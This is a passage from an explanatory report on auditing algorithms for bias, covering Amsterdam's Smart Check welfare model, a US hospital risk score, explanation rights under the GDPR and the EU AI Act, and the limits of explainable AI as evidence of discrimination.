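The public record is partly out of date. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. But it still includes a claim, which predates the pilot's results, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

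Measurement could not settle some objections to the project. In the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of the dispute, de Koning considered Smart Check a step towards fairer and more transparent welfare, while de Zwart thought it endangered recipients' rights whatever technical adjustments were made. Equal error rates would not have resolved de Zwart's objection, since a city can distribute needless investigations evenly and still carry out too many.

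### Getting hold of the evidence

The main obstacle in both audits was access. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, and data on patients' later health, which they describe as a rare opportunity. Lighthouse Reports obtained Amsterdam's code and documents through a public records request, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed tests for the city to run on the real data. The city returned counts of right and wrong flags for eight groupings of applicants, for three datasets and for the model before and after reweighting.

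Lighthouse Reports thinks this arrangement could become a template for auditing public systems without exposing personal data. But it depends on trusting the organization under audit. The journalists saw no sign that the city had altered its figures, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, including its split of the data into training and test sets.

Outsiders without access to a model can sometimes compare its results across groups, as in the 2025 evaluation of Meta's ad delivery. Such an audit can show that a remedy has side effects, but is less able to show which part of the system causes them.

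### Using an explanation to contest a decision

The most direct use of an explanation for the person affected is to challenge a particular result. An applicant who learns that a lender counted a debt they have already repaid can ask for a correction without knowing how the model treats anyone else.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have long required a creditor that refuses an application to be ready to give the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Creditors usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances too high relative to credit limits.

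In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disputed for years what that meant. The EU's Court of Justice clarified it on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

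The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both parties.

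This right mainly concerns fully automated decisions. In Amsterdam, staff checked each flag and made the final decision, so the city could say that it did not use automated decision-making. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final choice. It lets people ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

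*Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) reviews the debate about explanations and the right to contest decisions. Many writers think people need an explanation before they can contest a decision, but they disagree about what information it must contain. Critics add that a right to appeal puts the burden on the person harmed by the decision. In research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to its use in welfare decisions.

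### Why one explanation seldom proves discrimination against a group

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least €30,000. It refuses Anna, who earns €28,000, and correctly explains that earning €2,000 more would have changed the result. Half of the lender's other applicants also earn less than €30,000.

The lender refuses women far more often than men if the low earners are mostly women, and refuses both equally often if the low earners are evenly split. The explanation Anna receives is the same in either case, because it depends on the lender's rule and her own income, while the gap in refusal rates depends on who the other applicants are. Collecting the explanations given to everyone the lender refused would not reveal this gap unless someone also recorded their sex and knew how many men and women had applied.

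Even a proven gap would not show that the lender had acted unlawfully. A court might ask whether the income rule predicts repayment, and whether another rule would work as well with a smaller gap. An explanation can identify the rule to investigate, but answering those questions requires data on repayment.

An individual explanation is much stronger evidence if the system takes the protected attribute as an input. If changing only Anna's recorded sex turned a refusal into an approval, this would show the system had treated her differently because of her sex. But few developers who expect an audit will include such an input, and neither the hospital score nor Smart Check did.

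Good evidence that a system is biased against a group may also be weak evidence that the bias affected a particular member. Amsterdam's first model flagged about 44 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation. At the Dutch rate, it would have flagged about 26. If closing this gap only removed flags, 26 of those 44 people would still have been flagged. The chance that the bias affected any one of the 44 personally is therefore less than even, despite good evidence that the group as a whole was worse off.

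### What EU law will give auditors, and when

An auditor looking for a pattern needs group labels, outcomes and documentation, none of which an individual explanation supplies. The European Union's AI Act provides for some of these, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The table shows the status of these rules as of December 2026. In the table, a provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it.

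| Article | What it does | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4a | Lets organizations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| 10 | Requires providers to look for bias in their data and address it | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Requires systems clear enough for deployers to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Requires a design that people can effectively oversee | 2 December 2027 |
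| 26 | Requires deployers to assign competent overseers, keep logs and inform affected people | 2 December 2027 |
| 77 | Gives equality and other rights bodies access to documentation | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Gives affected people a right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |

The December 2027 date applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many used for credit, hiring and public benefits. The same duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

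The two rights that formally apply already may not achieve much yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use that right before then. Article 77 gives rights bodies access, through the authority that supervises the market, to documentation that the Act requires, but there may be little to request until the duties to produce most of it begin.

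The duties generally apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged model from before December 2027 without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 4a addresses the lack of group labels, a recurring problem in research on bias. An organization may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deleting the data could make it harder to measure the same groups again after an update, which the Amsterdam pilot showed to be necessary. The ban on sharing could also rule out a fully independent check of the records, which makes Amsterdam's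 way of running outsiders' tests more attractive. For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, the article permits a search for bias but does not require one.

The technical standards meant to turn the Act's general duties into specific tests are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, dismisses the Omnibus changes as more cosmetic than real and says the EU has mainly given itself more time.

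Even after the duties begin, they don't specify which explanations to provide. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) examined a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. They point out that the Act mainly regulates providers and deployers, and does little to address the clinicians who use the output or the patients it affects. They think XAI can help with transparency and oversight but can't replace risk management or legal assessment.

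### American audits and the missing figures

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Since July 2023, a narrower rule in New York City has barred employers from screening candidates with automated tools that haven't had a bias audit. These audits compare how often a tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. They don't require evidence of how the rejected candidates would have done in the job, so a tool could pass while making many more mistakes about one group than another.

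There is even less public evidence about medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 AI-assisted devices by May 2025. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of such devices that found fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age subgroups and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors.

A manufacturer that reports the race of its test patients doesn't necessarily report accuracy by race. It might report that 12% of them were Black without reporting how often the device missed disease in those patients. The share of devices with published error rates for each group could therefore be lower than these percentages. Some manufacturers may have done the analysis and not published it, but a hospital choosing between two devices can't tell whether they did. Even published results by race and age would not necessarily reveal the largest gaps,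 since the chest X-ray study found its largest gaps in groups not defined by any recorded attribute.

### Showing what a developer knew

Explanations and documentation can also help establish whether a developer knew about a fault, or should have, by showing what information it had at the time. If an attribution report from before launch listed postcode as the strongest input to a credit score, the lender could not easily claim that it had never considered whether postcode was a proxy for a protected characteristic. The report would need to cover the version in use, since attributions can change when a model is retrained.

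The developer of the hospital score could have known about the risk without an attribution. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. But predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they did it. A defender of the developer could point to that practice, and a critic could reply that the whole industry had overlooked a known problem.

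Testing creates a record that can be used against the organization that did it. Amsterdam tested its model, documented the bias and gave its code to journalists, so the details of the failure are public. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. If the law penalizes only known bias, not testing for it may be safer for an organization.

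Lawmakers can reduce that incentive by requiring tests, or by making the lack of them count against an employer. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, take the second approach. Whether an employer tested for bias is relevant in a discrimination case, and the quality of the tests, their results and the employer's response can also matter. An employer that found a gap and ignored it could therefore be in a worse position than one that corrected it, while an employer that never tested would have no testing to cite in its defence.

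### Claims about explanation and fairness

Researchers have often claimed more for explanations than these audits support. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 papers and identified seven typical claims about how XAI benefits fairness. They found that the claims were often vague, lacked a clear account of what fairness requires, or did not match what XAI methods can do. They recommend treating XAI as one of many tools for working on fairness, and specifying which method is supposed to help whom with which kind of fairness.

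Pi reports the same optimism about explainability in policy documents. In one survey of AI principles, 26 of the 28 that addressed explainability also mentioned fairness. Supporters argue that explanations let people see whether a decision depended on a protected attribute, and that attributions can show how much each input contributes to a gap between groups. Critics reply that checking whether a model uses features tied to a protected attribute resembles "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system is fair if it ignores the attribute. Such a check doesn't show whether the data are biased.

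The two audits support the critics on this point. Neither system used race or nationality as an input, yet both produced large gaps between groups. The hospital score's bias came from the outcome the developer chose to predict. In Amsterdam, the labels came from staff whose judgments may have been biased. An explanation of the model's inputs would not have revealed the source of the hospital score's bias, and it would have been incomplete for the Amsterdam system.

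The case for explanations is stronger when the question is about one decision or one suspected input. The Austrian phone customer wanted to know why a company had refused a €10 contract, and could not have learned that from a table of error rates by group. Once an auditor has found a gap, attributions can also suggest which inputs to examine first, as long as someone then checks the suspicion by changing the inputs or the training data.

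Pi also warns that people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias. An auditor should therefore be able to run the model and compare its decisions with independently recorded outcomes, rather than rely only on explanations the developer supplies.
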